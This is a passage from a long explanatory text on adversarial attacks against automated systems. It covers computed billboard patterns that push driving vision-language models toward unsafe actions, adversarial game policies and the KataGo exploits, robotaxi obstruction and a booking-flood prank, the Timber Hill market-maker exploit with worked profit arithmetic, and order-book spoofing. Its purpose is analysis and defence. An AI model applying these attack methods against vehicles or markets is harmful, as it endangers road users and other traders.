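A defence that checks words does not stop an attack that uses a picture without any. *Physical Adversarial Infrastructure Attacks on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues, 2026), a study for the engineering society SAE, describes an attack on Dolphins, a vision-language model for driving, using computed patterns on advertising panels in the CARLA simulator. The patterns succeeded in 76 per cent of frames overall. A longer paper by the same group, *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (2026), reports overall success rates of 73.5 per cent against OmniDrive and 75 per cent against LeapVAD, two other such models. Without a pattern, the three models recommended an inappropriate action in 3.8 to 6.3 per cent of frames.

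In one scene, a pedestrian was on a crossing, and the attack used a pattern on a bus shelter to try to make the model recommend accelerating. In the other, it used a billboard beside a motorway to try to cause a right turn into a concrete barrier. At the crossing, Dolphins' output mentioned the pedestrian in 92.3 per cent of frames without the pattern and 21.2 per cent with it. This failure is mostly perceptual, unlike GPT-4o's mistake in the corridor.

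LeapVAD's errors look more like a mixture of the two. It mentioned the pedestrian in 48.2 per cent of attacked frames and recommended accelerating in 68.4 per cent. These add up to 116.6 per cent, so it must have done both in at least 16.6 per cent of frames. However, Fernandez and colleagues detected mentions by searching for words such as "pedestrian", so a statement that no pedestrian was there might count as a mention.

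According to the longer paper, the wrong answers lasted for 6 to 8 frames in a row, which would defeat a filter that waits for 3 to 5 frames to agree. The motorway result is hard to reconcile with the same paper's finding that the attacks failed beyond 30 metres, because seven frames half a second apart span three seconds, in which a car at 85 km/h covers about 70 metres. The success rates also count recommended actions, not crashes.

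Burbano and colleagues also tested computed patterns against LLaVA, a general-purpose model, in the landing task. Each pattern took about 6,000 queries to the model to prepare. The patterns succeeded 10 per cent of the time when they covered 5.5 per cent of the image and 40 per cent of the time when they covered 64 per cent. Burbano and colleagues take this as a reason to prefer words. Results from Fernandez and colleagues at Clemson University suggest that driving models may be less resistant to such patterns.

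### Language models in cars on the road in 2026

Waymo's robotaxis use a vision-language model. Waymo's *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (2025) describes a main model with two components. A sensor fusion encoder combines camera, lidar and radar data for quick reactions, and a "Driving VLM" interprets complicated scenes. Waymo (2026) likewise assigns instantaneous control to sensor fusion and slower reasoning to vision-language models. A diagram Waymo presented in 2026 shows both components with a decoder, and includes driving actions among the results. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* reports that this model controls the commercial fleet. The vision-language model can therefore influence the driving, although the diagram does not show how much weight it has relative to the lidar and radar.

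The Chinese carmaker Li Auto states in an April 2026 stock-exchange filing that its i8 and i6 models come with its "VLA Driver" as standard. VLA stands for vision-language-action, a type of model that turns images and language into driving actions. Gasgoo's *Li Auto OTA 8.2 Update Released, Enhanced VLA Driver Model Launches* describes an update that uses steering and pedal data to improve how the model controls direction and speed. On 10 September 2026 the company began sending version 2.0 to cars already on the road, covering nearly a million users, according to Internet Info Agency's *Li Auto Launches Maha VLA 2.0 and OTA 8.6 on September 10* (2026). Li Auto sells the system as assisted driving, so a human driver can still intervene.

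Other makers may also use language models. None of the attack studies tested a Waymo or Li Auto car, and a model's presence in the control system does not prove that a stranger's sign could redirect it.

### What other sensors and maps can check

Burbano thinks CHAI could be a real threat because the printed signs worked outside the simulator, and the UC Santa Cruz announcement quotes him calling for new defences. Ismail (2026), in *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked*, put the warning to people in the industry. A source at a self-driving company told him that no production car is yet governed solely by a vision-language model. That is consistent with the accounts from Waymo and Li Auto, but it does not rule out production cars that are partly governed by one.

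Mobileye replied that the attack would matter only to a system that relied on one such model for everything. Its own system combines several models with mathematical safety rules, and one component checks the route that another proposes. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Waymo's head of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, similarly says that even the best models still hallucinate and that relying on a single end-to-end system introduces risks. Waymo also describes safety checks that run while the car drives.

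These replies are persuasive about collisions. If a sign tells a car to drive through a crossing, lidar and radar can still detect the pedestrians, and a separate rule can forbid the manoeuvre. DriveLM had no lidar, radar or independent safety rule in the CHAI tests, so the attack's 81.8 per cent success rate against it is a poor estimate of how often the attack would work on a robotaxi.

Cross-checks between sensors are weaker against a sign that sends the car somewhere that looks harmless. Lidar and radar can confirm that a side street is empty, but they cannot read the sign or judge whether the car should turn there. In Mobileye's example, the sensors take a majority vote on whether to brake, which works because each sensor has evidence about that, whereas only the camera has evidence about what a sign instructs.

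A map can fill part of that gap. It would rule out a turn the wrong way into a one-way street, and Mobileye adds data from other vehicles. If a new sign appears and other cars don't follow it, the system gives the sign less weight, so a forged diversion would have little effect on a busy road. But the first car to reach a real diversion would also lack evidence from other cars, and on a quiet road at night there may be no other cars to provide it.

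## Opponents and road users whose conduct is the attack

An outsider can mislead another agent by the way they move, without a sign, a laser or a printed pattern, because the agent observes the people and vehicles around it. Gleave and colleagues first described this kind of attacker and tested the idea on simulated robots that play physical games against each other.

### A game with one player left

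Let π be the fixed victim's policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, and let *T*(*s*, *a*, *b*) describe what happens next when the game is in state *s*, the attacker takes action *a* and the victim takes action *b*. From the attacker's side, the game then follows the rule

*T*′(*s*, *a*) = *T*(*s*, *a*, *b*), with *b* drawn from π(*s*)

This is an ordinary problem for reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and gradually favours those that earn rewards. The attacker looks for the policy with the highest expected value of

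Σ γᵗ*r*ₜ

where *r*ₜ is the reward at step *t* and γ, a number slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Gleave and colleagues gave a reward only at the end of each game, positive for a win and negative for a loss or a draw. Without the victim's weights, the attacker had to discover *T*′ by playing.

Another team had already trained the victims for between 680 million and 1.36 billion time steps by self-play, in which a program practises against older versions of its opponent. The adversaries trained for 20 million time steps, less than 3 per cent as many. Training each adversary took about eight hours on four processor cores.

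### The blocker that never stands up

In the game You Shall Not Pass, a humanoid runner tries to reach a finish line and a humanoid blocker tries to stop it. A normal blocker, trained by self-play, won 47 per cent of games. The adversarial blocker won 86 per cent without ever standing up. It dropped to the ground and lay in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched. The adversary in a penalty shoot-out also never stood up.

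In sumo, a player that falls loses at once, so the adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88 per cent of matches while trying to tackle it. Against two other victims, the adversary won only 62 and 45 per cent of matches, less often than the best normal opponents did.

Each robot observes its opponent's joint positions as well as its own body. To test whether the blocker won by affecting what the runner observed, Gleave and colleagues replaced the blocker's joint positions in the runner's input with fixed values from a typical starting pose, so the runner could not see what the blocker was doing. They did not retrain the blocker.

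| Blocker | Games won against the normal runner | Games won against the masked runner |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 47% | 78% |
| Adversarial | 86% | 1% at most |

The runner beat the adversary in 99 per cent of games when a mask hid the adversary's position from it. The adversary's body could still obstruct the track just as well, so the mask would not have helped if the adversary had been winning by getting in the way. The information about the adversary's position must therefore have been what made the runner fall. An ideally rational agent never does worse for knowing more, because it can ignore what it doesn't need, but the runner had not learned to ignore an adversary on the ground.

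Gleave and colleagues tested whether any strange behaviour would confuse the victims, using one opponent that moved at random and another that exerted no force. Both won less than 1 per cent of games in sumo and You Shall Not Pass, so unfamiliarity was not enough in those games. They won 30 to 50 per cent of penalty shoot-outs, which suggests that the victim often failed there without interference. The adversaries also produced activity inside the victims' networks that was less typical of normal play than the activity produced by the random opponent.

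The researchers expected an attack to work better when the attacker controls more of the numbers that the victim observes. They compared sumo between humanoids, whose joint positions take up 24 numbers, with sumo between four-legged robots called Ants, whose positions take up 15. The adversary won far less often in the Ant version. However, the robots' bodies also differed, and a four-legged robot is probably harder to topple, so the count of numbers may not fully explain the result.

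### Retraining the victim

The obvious defence is to fine-tune the victim by training it further against the adversary that beats it. This cut the adversarial blocker's win rate from 87 to around 10 per cent. But a runner fine-tuned against the adversary alone lost its skill against a normal blocker. A runner fine-tuned against both kept more of that skill, although the normal blocker's win rate still rose from 48 to 57 per cent.

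Gleave and colleagues then trained new adversaries against the retrained runners. These adversaries won at least as often as the first one had, but they did so by lying flat and tripping the runners. The retraining may therefore have made the runners harder to confuse, even though they lost no less often. The researchers consider training on a larger scale against many varied opponents a promising next step.

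Later work on the board game Go gives less reason for optimism. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary that won over 97 per cent of games against KataGo, the strongest openly available Go program, yet lost to amateurs. It made only legal moves, and its play led KataGo to let it capture a large ring of stones. During training it could run KataGo's network on any position, which an attacker who only watched KataGo play could not do, but human experts later won with the same trick unaided. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tried three defences: training KataGo on examples of the trick, alternating attack and retraining for nine rounds, and using a different type of network. Newly trained adversaries beat all three. After the nine rounds, one adversary won 81 per cent of games, although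 training it took less than 5 per cent of the computing used to train the defended program. Its win rate fell to 4 per cent when the program searched eight times as much before each move, according to *Iterated adversarial training*, a page on the project's website. Another adversary still won 42 per cent when that search was increased a further 16-fold.

### Cars trained to cause crashes

Researchers use the same method to look for weaknesses in driving software. In a simulator, they leave the driving program unchanged and train the cars around it to make it fail. *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that a driving agent trained among cars that follow fixed rules drives worse when trained adversaries replace those cars.

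Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *AED*, trained groups of two or three cars on a simulated motorway and a simulated roundabout. Each group practised for 10 million steps against one of three research driving programs, two that plan by calculation and one that uses a neural network. A language model wrote candidate reward rules for three kinds of crash, and people picked the best after reviewing the results and videos. A run counted as a success only if the tested program was responsible for the crash. On the motorway, the trained cars caused such a crash during a left lane change in 89 to 100 per cent of runs. On the roundabout, each kind of crash occurred in at most 25 per cent of runs.

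A stranger would find this hard to copy. Someone with one car cannot coordinate three, and taking control of other people's cars would mean breaking into their software, as *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out. The same paper criticises most research on adversarial policies for assuming that the attacker observes the whole environment, including whether the victim is completing its task. Nobody can practise millions of steps of dangerous driving against a robotaxi in traffic, so a stranger would also need a copy of its software to practise on, or a substitute similar enough for the attack to transfer.

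### Avoidable and unavoidable crashes

A car that swerves into another from a metre away will hit it no matter who or what is driving the other car. Crashes like this are easy to produce and reveal nothing about the victim's software, so a study that counts every collision will overstate the software's weaknesses.

Mei, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *From Attacks to Curricula*, give an exact definition of a fair test. Let *J*(π, φ) be the score that driving policy π earns in scenario φ, with a heavy penalty for crashing, and let δ be the lowest score that counts as safe. The scenario is solvable if

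max over π of *J*(π, φ) ≥ δ

which means that at least one possible driver would have got through safely. Plausible behaviour by the attacking car does not guarantee this. Its path may look quite reasonable and still leave the victim no way out.

The distinction also matters when a developer trains a car on the crashes. In an unsolvable scenario, the car receives the same large penalty whatever it does, so it cannot learn which action was better. Mei and colleagues argue that it then becomes overly cautious everywhere. They used traffic recorded by Waymo to train a car on solvable scenarios matched to its current ability. The car crashed less often than with the other methods they tested and needed up to 40.6 per cent fewer training steps.

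Nobody can test an attack against every possible driver, so each team uses a substitute for the definition. Mei and colleagues use a rule-based expert driver to teach their scenario generator which attacks are survivable. *FREA* (2024) guides the adversary away from crashes that no driver could prevent, using the set of situations from which a car could still avoid a collision. *SaFeR* (2026) uses the same idea but acknowledges that its software learns only part of the true set. It may therefore reject some attacks that a good driver would have survived.

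*Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) replays each crash with a reference driver in the victim's place. The reference driver is a model linked to UN R157, a United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping. If the model avoids the crash, the crash was preventable. A crash it doesn't avoid may still have been preventable, because the model only controls its speed along the victim's recorded path and another driver might have steered clear. The method therefore gives a lower bound on the number of preventable crashes.

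Ghazal, Gaaloul and Maxim (2026), in *Teach-to-Crash*, use a simpler rule that probably errs the other way. Their attacking cars follow scripts written by language models instead of learned policies. They examine the two seconds before each crash and call it avoidable if, at any moment, the tested car had at least 5 metres of free space to one side or a clear distance ahead greater than

*d* = *v*²/(2*a*) + 1.5

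where *v* is its speed in metres per second and *a* is braking of 6.5 metres per second squared. At 30 miles per hour, *d* is about 15 metres. The formula leaves no time to notice the danger, and a delay of half a second at that speed would add nearly 7 metres. A crash can also count as avoidable because the road was clear a moment before another car cut in, when the tested car had no reason to brake.

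By this rule, 60 per cent of the crashes were avoidable when CARLA's built-in autopilot was driving. That is the average of 40 per cent in one set-up and 80 per cent in another, which differed in how the tested car chose its speed. Ghazal and colleagues chose the thresholds themselves and call the measure weak evidence of a correctable fault.

Qiu and colleagues judge who is responsible for a crash, which is a separate question from whether the car could have avoided it. A car may be able to avoid a crash that is entirely someone else's fault, for example by braking for a driver who runs a red light. Their method had to learn this distinction. In one motorway test, 62 per cent of the recorded runs were at first "ineffective accidents", which did not expose the intended fault. After further training to filter these out, 89 per cent of runs ended in the intended kind of crash.

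### Exploiting a cautious driver

A stranger can take advantage of another car's behaviour without causing a crash. Gleave and colleagues chose zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, because in a collaborative game such as driving "even the optimal policy may be exploitable". In a zero-sum game, the best policy guarantees a certain average result against every opponent, so a player that does worse than that against an opponent must be making mistakes. There is no such guarantee in driving, because both drivers lose in a crash and one may be more willing to risk it.

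Suppose that two cars reach a narrow gap together. If the automated car gives way, the delay costs it *D*. If it goes first, there is a probability *p* that the other driver won't stop, and a crash costs *C*. Giving way is the better choice whenever *pC* > *D*, or

*p* > *D*/*C*

If a crash is 10,000 times as bad as a short delay, the car should give way whenever the chance that the other driver won't stop exceeds 1 in 10,000. An aggressive driver can easily seem that unlikely to stop, and so go first every time. The car loses time at each encounter, but its software has no defect, and a version that refused to give way would eventually kill someone. Anyone who can predict how an automated system will respond can trigger that response, as two day traders did with an automated market maker.

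Stopping for a person in the road protects life, but caution can still be excessive, as when the car stays stopped after the person has gone. A developer can shorten this extra delay without making the car less safe, for instance by letting remote staff assess the scene. Cars that became overly cautious from training on unsolvable attacks would be especially easy to delay.

### Obstruction of working robotaxis

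People have stopped robotaxis in service without using any machine learning. In July 2023, the activist group Safe Street Rebel stopped Waymo and Cruise cars in San Francisco by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. California's regulator was about to vote on letting both companies charge for rides throughout the city. The activists considered the cars unsafe and wanted regulators to listen to the people affected, according to KSL TV's *San Francisco activists use orange cones to thwart robotaxis*. Mission Local followed one group that stopped two cars within 45 minutes, and noted that company staff could arrive within ten minutes to free the cars.

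The usual explanation, given in Cuthbertson's *Man accused of ‘trapping’ Waymos and pelting them with eggs*, is that the software treats the cone as a construction hazard that it must not pass. Waymo said the activists misunderstood how its cars work, called the protest vandalism and said it would notify the police, according to The Drive's *Grumpy Locals Are Sabotaging Cruise and Waymo Robotaxis With Traffic Cones*. Cruise told Fortune (2023) that the cones had little impact on its fleet but could cause congestion. The organisers weren't sure the protest was legal and spoke to NPR only anonymously, KQED reported.

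Stopping is a defensible response to an unexplained object on the bonnet. A human driver would probably stop too, but could then get out and remove it, which an empty robotaxi cannot do. The attack costs almost nothing and immobilises the whole vehicle, but only until somebody lifts the cone off.

A crowd can have the same effect. *Waymos stalled, confused in San Francisco* (Wang, 2025) describes an early-morning incident in which people blocked a Waymo and sat on it, and three Waymos stalled. Police cleared a path. Waymo condemned vandalism and said the car was empty and had no visible damage.

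In Denver, police and Waymo link one man to at least 30 incidents since the service began there in September 2026. He used his car to block Waymo's, sometimes put cones around them, and threw eggs. At least one car had a passenger, who said he felt safe, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *A man in Denver has trapped and egged Waymo cars 30 times*. Attack of the Fanboy puts the cost of cleaning at about $2,000 so far, while Cuthbertson puts it at $800 to $2,000 per vehicle. Waymo sought charges over seven incidents. Stumpf reports in *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months* that prosecutors at first saw no crime because the eggs had caused no damage, and that officials were still looking into the matter in early December.

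Obstruction can also backfire. Residents of a dead-end street in Atlanta, where up to 50 empty Waymos had turned round in an hour, put a toy traffic sign at the entrance to keep them out. Eight cars got stuck there instead, according to Artvoice's *Waymo Cars Invaded An Atlanta Neighborhood And Residents Fought Back* (2026). Waymo apologised and said it had fixed the routing.

In July 2025, a group in San Francisco attacked Waymo's booking system rather than its cars' sensors. Fifty people went to a dead-end street at dusk, each ordered a car, and nobody got in. The organiser, Riley Walz, called it a "Waymo DDoS", after the attacks that overload a website with requests. GoogleWatchBlog's *Waymo* (2025) explains that an account can normally order only one car, so the group used 50 accounts and phones. The attack was institutionally realisable because the company accepts each of these steps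 from an ordinary customer. Each person paid a $5 no-show fee, which came to $250 for the group.

The cars waited about ten minutes and then drove away, apparently without trouble. According to Σκουφής in *Πενήντα ρομποταξί Waymo εγκλωβίστηκαν σε αδιέξοδο μετά από διαδικτυακή φάρσα*, Waymo said its system quickly recognised the unusual gathering and rejected further requests within two blocks until morning. This would also have turned away genuine passengers nearby. GoogleWatchBlog adds that the company could hardly have refused the original orders on suspicion, because the end of a concert produces the same sudden demand.

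## Two day traders against Timber Hill's market-making program

In 2007 and 2008, two Norwegian day traders made money by exploiting an automated trading program through ordinary purchases and sales of shares, much as the fifty people who ordered Waymos to a dead-end street used the booking system as any customer could. The traders worked over the internet, usually sold everything by the end of the day, and did not know each other. Finextra's *Norwegian court acquits day traders in algo cracking case* names them as Svend Egil Larsen and Peder Veiby. The fullest account of their trading is the Supreme Court judgment, Norges Høyesterett's *HR-2012-00919-A* (2012).

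Timber Hill, a unit of the American company Interactive Brokers, used the program as a market maker. A market maker continuously quotes a price at which it will buy (the bid) and a higher price at which it will sell (the ask), and earns the difference (the spread). Market makers commonly raise both quotes after someone buys, because the buyer may know a reason the shares are worth more. A large purchase is usually stronger evidence of such a reason than a small one. But in some thinly traded Oslo shares, Timber Hill's program moved its quotes after every trade, regardless of size, even if the buyer took only part of its offer.

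Both men watched orders and trades, noticed the pattern and guessed that a computer was behind it. They didn't need the program's code. "After acting against it a few times, you see how it behaves," Larsen told a Norwegian newspaper, according to Information Age. This was a black-box attack that didn't depend on transfer from another model, because anyone with a brokerage account could trade a few shares with the program and see how it responded.

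### How small purchases raised the price of a large block

The judgment divides the method into three phases. First, the trader bought a relatively large block of shares at the program's ask, and the completed trade confirmed that Timber Hill was the seller. He then bought a few shares at a time. After each purchase, the program withdrew the rest of its offer and posted a higher bid and ask. Once the bid was high enough, he sold all his shares back to the program, this time supplying the full number it was bidding for. Both men also used the method in reverse, by selling a large block, pushing the quotes down with small sales, and buying the shares back for less.

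In an invented example, the program starts with a bid of 99.50 kroner and an ask of 100.50, and raises both by 0.50 after each purchase.

| Shares bought | Price | Cost | Bid and ask afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100.50 | 100,500 | 100.00 and 101.00 |
| 10 | 101.00 | 1,010 | 100.50 and 101.50 |
| 10 | 101.50 | 1,015 | 101.00 and 102.00 |
| 10 | 102.00 | 1,020 | 101.50 and 102.50 |
| 10 | 102.50 | 1,025 | 102.00 and 103.00 |
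| 10 | 103.00 | 1,030 | 102.50 and 103.50 |

The trader has paid 105,600 kroner for 1,050 shares. If he sells them all at the new bid of 102.50, he receives 107,625 kroner and gains 2,025 before fees.

Nearly all the gain comes from the large block. If the block contains *Q* shares, the spread is *S*, and each of *n* purchases raises the quotes by *h*, the gain on the block is

*Q*(*nh* − *S*)

Here that is 1,000 × (6 × 0.50 − 1), or 2,000 kroner. The block breaks even after the second purchase and is in profit from the third. The five small purchases matter because they move the quotes, and together they add only 25 kroner to the gain.

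The method works because buying ten shares moves the quotes as far as buying a thousand does. If the program instead raised its quotes in proportion to the number of shares bought, by 0.50 per 1,000, the five small purchases would raise the bid by only 0.025 in total, to 100.025. The trader would then lose about 524 kroner by selling.

Selling the shares back is the difficult part, because the program also lowers its quotes each time it buys. If it bids for only part of the holding at a time, the trader gets less for each successive lot. The next table assumes equal lots and a drop of 0.50 after each one.

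| How the trader sells 1,050 shares | Price of the last lot | Gain or loss before fees |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | 102.50 | +2,025 |
| 3 lots of 350 | 101.50 | +1,500 |
| 7 lots of 150 | 99.50 | +450 |
| 10 lots of 105 | 98.00 | −337.50 |

In the real trades, too, the last shares often sold for less than the first. The trader therefore had to raise the price with small trades and sell in large ones.

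According to the judgment, the method worked mainly because of the program's design. It also mattered that few other people traded these shares, so nobody was likely to disturb the price. The trader also had to finish quickly, often within a few minutes. If someone else had sold shares to the program first, its bid would have dropped before he could use it.

### Four months of trading and a pause

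The case concerned shares in Hafslund B, Wilh. Wilhelmsen and Odfjell B. Prosecutors charged one man with 42 instances between 21 November 2007 and 31 March 2008, and the other with 30 between 9 January and 14 March 2008. Their gross gains were NOK 243,000 and NOK 156,442, or about NOK 5,800 and NOK 5,200 per instance. Brokerage fees reduced these gains, and the men sometimes lost money.

The Oslo exchange's surveillance system set off automatic alarms several times, and staff discussed the pattern repeatedly between December 2007 and March 2008. They assigned a case officer in February. On 14 March, trading in Odfjell B became so heavy and the price so unstable that the head of surveillance paused trading in the share. Larsen said the trouble began when he was "bored in Florida" and placed some larger trades, according to AmCham Norway's *Norwegian Day Traders Cleared of Wrongdoing*, which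 reprints a Financial Times report. The charges against one of the men cover conduct that continued for another two weeks after the pause.

According to *Robotsaken* ("The Robot Case"), a set of seminar slides by Kjøde (2010), the exchange examined well over 100 instances before reporting the case to the financial regulator. The same three exchange members took part in every instance, and in most they accounted for 80 to 90 per cent of the shares traded. This made the pattern easy to find, but deciding whether it was illegal took longer.

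Timber Hill fixed the weakness by changing the program so that it no longer moved its quotes after every trade. Many people asked the exchange whether the firm was itself at fault for running such a program. Prosecutors did not charge the firm, and Kjøde left open whether it had broken the exchange's rules for members.

### Conviction and acquittal

Norway's Securities Trading Act followed a European Union directive of 2003. It counted trades as market manipulation if they were likely to give false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price, or if they secured a price at an abnormal or artificial level. In October 2010, Oslo District Court convicted both men, gave them suspended prison sentences of 120 and 90 days, and confiscated 165,000 and 105,000 kroner. A year later, the Borgarting Court of Appeal acquitted them. The prosecution appealed on the law alone, and on 2 May 2012 the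 Supreme Court upheld the acquittals by three votes to two.

All five judges nevertheless agreed that the conduct fell within both definitions. Buying shares to profit from short-term price movements is common and misleads nobody, but in the second phase the two men bought shares to create the movement, so their purchases suggested demand that did not exist. The judges considered the resulting price artificial because it came from the program's automatic response, not from ordinary supply and demand.

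The defence argued that the men had bought and paid for every share, but the court held that real trades can also be manipulation. Experts also argued that a rational trader who saw the pattern repeat would understand it and not be misled. Judge Webster, who wrote the leading opinion, replied that this took a trained eye, because others could see that the trades came through the same broker but not that one person was behind them all. The short duration of the price changes did not help the defence either. The EU's Court of Justice had ruled in 2011 that an artificial price need not last for any minimum time, in a case where a trader pushed a share down to 73 euros for one second, bought 4,350 shares in that second and soon saw the price settle at 80.15 euros.

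The men escaped punishment because of an unwritten principle of Norwegian criminal law, the general reservation of unlawfulness. It protects conduct that fits the wording of a statute but that lawmakers did not intend to punish. The definition of manipulation needs such a limit because it also covers ordinary trading. For example, an investor who wants many shares may place only small orders to keep the price from rising. This gives a misleading picture of demand, but the judges were certain that lawmakers never meant to forbid it.

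### Why the judges disagreed

Webster wrote for the majority that the main questions were how the market regarded the conduct and whether it had harmed the market or could have. She accepted that the men had clearly intended to manipulate the price and had no respectable purpose, but she decided in their favour, with some doubt. Judge Tønder, whose dissent Judge Tjomsland joined, disagreed with almost every reason she gave.

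Webster wrote that the men had given no false information and had acted in full view, and that the price rose because of how Timber Hill had programmed its software. Tønder doubted that "full openness" was an apt description. Webster's own finding that other traders could not see who was behind the purchases supports Tønder, because the plan connecting the trades was not public even though the trades were.

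**Harm to the market.** The men were small traders who mostly bought less than the program was offering. The experts thought that other traders might have concluded the price was too low if someone had bought the whole offer, but not from these smaller purchases. On this view, the effect ended with each short price swing. Tønder replied that losses to others are hard to establish. The head of derivatives at the bank DnB NOR Markets had contacted the exchange several times, and swings in one of the shares had affected the bank's derivatives. Tønder also refused to excuse the men for trading on a small scale, since one had done so for profit 42 times and the other 30 times.

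Webster's view of the harm is hard to reconcile with her finding that the trades could mislead the market. The two are consistent only if the danger of misleading someone was real but small. That is plausible for three thinly traded shares, but much less so for a widely traded one.

The majority thought the men had helped the market by exposing an irrational program, which Timber Hill then corrected. They also thought the men's conduct resembled ordinary trading, in which people try to predict how others will act. Tønder pointed out that the men could have told the regulator about the flaw but instead exploited it for months, until they were caught. He also rejected the comparison with a bad human trader, because a person who kept losing money this way would soon notice and stop, whereas a program continues until the people responsible for it discover the fault.

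The two court-appointed experts and several other market participants considered the method generally accepted. Tønder gave this little weight because it was unclear whether they approved of the method or only thought it had done little damage. In any case, only the regulator could approve a market practice under the statute, and it had not approved this one.

Webster also argued that a firm may reasonably choose a simple program and accept some losses to people who work out its rules, because a better program might cost more than it saved. She was reluctant to use criminal law to stop investors from adapting to such a program. Her argument could apply to many other automated programs. It is persuasive where the firm bears the loss, but it does not address harm to anyone else who relies on the price.

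An American federal court reached a similar conclusion in 2018, when it held that being smarter than the other party to a swap, a kind of financial contract, is not illegal. According to WilmerHale's *Court Again Rejects a CFTC Manipulation Claim* (2018), the ruling protects traders who act on an honest economic analysis and genuinely want to trade on the terms they offer, and also traders whose trades create no artificial price. The two Norwegians would have found it harder to meet either condition, because their small purchases were meant to provoke the program and all five Norwegian judges thought the resulting prices artificial.

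The Supreme Court of Norway's English summary (2012) includes among the majority's reasons that the men "did not in effect manipulate". The judgment is more cautiously worded and offers this only as another way of describing their conduct. In *Robotsaken* (Knudsen, 2012), the prosecutor in the case listed the regulation the EU was preparing among the matters that might affect later cases.

### The same trades under the Market Abuse Regulation

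That regulation, the EU's Market Abuse Regulation of 2014, now applies as Norwegian law. Like the older definition, its basic definition of manipulation covers misleading signals and artificial prices. The Timber Hill trades already met the older definition, so the outcome under the new one would depend on whether the unwritten exception still protects such trades.

The regulation's written exception requires both a legitimate reason and a market practice that the regulator has accepted. *Vedtak om overtredelsesgebyr* (2026), a decision by Norway's financial regulator, Finanstilsynet, states that Norway has accepted no such practices. The two men could therefore not use the exception, but they could not have used its predecessor in 2012 either, and their acquittal rested on the broader principle of criminal law.

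Later decisions show that real purchases can still lead to a fine. In 2023, a shareholder in the company Hynion made 196 purchases of less than 250 kroner each, paying 6,090 kroner for the shares and 7,644 kroner in brokerage fees. More than 120 of the purchases raised the price by at least one per cent. The finance ministry upheld a fine of 100,000 kroner, concluding that he had no genuine wish to buy and that his trades were likely to mislead the market (Finansdepartementet, 2025). It applied only the written exception and found that he had shown no legitimate reason.

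These purchases resemble the second phase of the Timber Hill trades, in which the men also bought a few shares to move the price. But the Hynion trades raised the last traded price, which other investors use as a guide, whereas the Supreme Court's majority thought the Timber Hill trades had hardly misled anyone except the program.

Finanstilsynet took a similar position in April 2026, when it fined the largest shareholder in NEXT Biometrics NOK 500,000 for purchases that raised the share's opening price. He argued that real trades with full economic effect cannot normally mislead. His appeal was still pending in June 2026, according to Beichmann and Skaane's *Aktuelle vedtak innen markedsmanipulasjon* (2026).

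The regulator, Finanstilsynet, also discussed the Timber Hill judgment in *Vedtak om overtredelsesgebyr*, a decision about orders that a trader meant to cancel. It noted that the judgment predates the Market Abuse Regulation, which widened and clarified the definition of manipulation. It also distinguished the two cases because the Timber Hill trades were real. The decision therefore limits the judgment's reach but doesn't settle whether the same trades would now be illegal.

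A trader who repeated the scheme in Norway today would probably face a fine, since the ministry has treated small, real purchases as manipulation when the buyer had no genuine interest in the shares. A criminal conviction is less certain. The regulation was meant to give European countries common rules, which is a reason to allow fewer national exceptions, but Tønder made that argument about the earlier directive and the majority still acquitted. No court reconsidered the exception in a case like Timber Hill's in any of these later decisions.

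## Spoofed orders and the 2010 Flash Crash

The two Norwegians who exploited Timber Hill's program paid for every share they used to move its quotes, whereas a spoofer tries to move a price with orders he intends to cancel before anyone fills them. Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded partly from his home in Hounslow, west London, placed such orders in an American futures market for several years. He was active on 6 May 2010, the day of the Flash Crash, when US share prices plunged and largely recovered in about 20 minutes. Regulators later accused him of contributing to the crash.

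### Why unfilled orders carry information

A sell order shows that somebody is willing to sell an asset at a stated price. When sell orders greatly outnumber buy orders, a few large sales could use up all the buy orders near the current price, so the price is more likely to fall than rise. In 2015, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, filed its *Complaint for Injunctive Relief, Civil Monetary Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* against Sarao. According to the complaint, many traders compare the totals of buy and sell orders, and many automated systems use the difference to decide how to trade.

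An algorithm can turn the comparison into a single number. If *B* is the quantity that people are offering to buy and *A* the quantity they are offering to sell, the order imbalance is

(*B* − *A*)/(*B* + *A*)

The order imbalance equals 1 when every order is to buy, −1 when every order is to sell, and 0 when the two sides match. Suppose the book holds 500 on each side, so the imbalance is 0. Someone then adds orders to sell another 1,500. Sell orders now total 2,000, and the imbalance is (500 − 2,000)/2,500, or −0.6, although nothing has traded. An algorithm with a rule to sell below −0.5 would then start making real sales.

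| Sell orders added | Total to buy | Total to sell | Imbalance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 500 | 0 |
| 500 | 500 | 1,000 | −0.33 |
| 1,500 | 500 | 2,000 | −0.60 |
| 3,000 | 500 | 3,500 | −0.75 |
| 9,000 | 500 | 9,500 | −0.90 |

Each further order matters less. The first 1,500 lower the imbalance by 0.6, but the next 1,500 lower it by only 0.15.

The result also depends on which orders the algorithm counts. In the market where Sarao traded, everyone could see the total quantity at each of the ten best prices on both sides, but not who had placed the orders. An algorithm that counts only orders at the best price ignores fake orders farther away, while one that counts all ten levels gives them full weight. As a compromise, a designer can give orders less weight the farther they are from the best price. A spoofer would then have to place his orders closer to the market, where other traders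 are more likely to fill them, but the algorithm would also lose some of the information in honest orders.

### Traders who learn from the book

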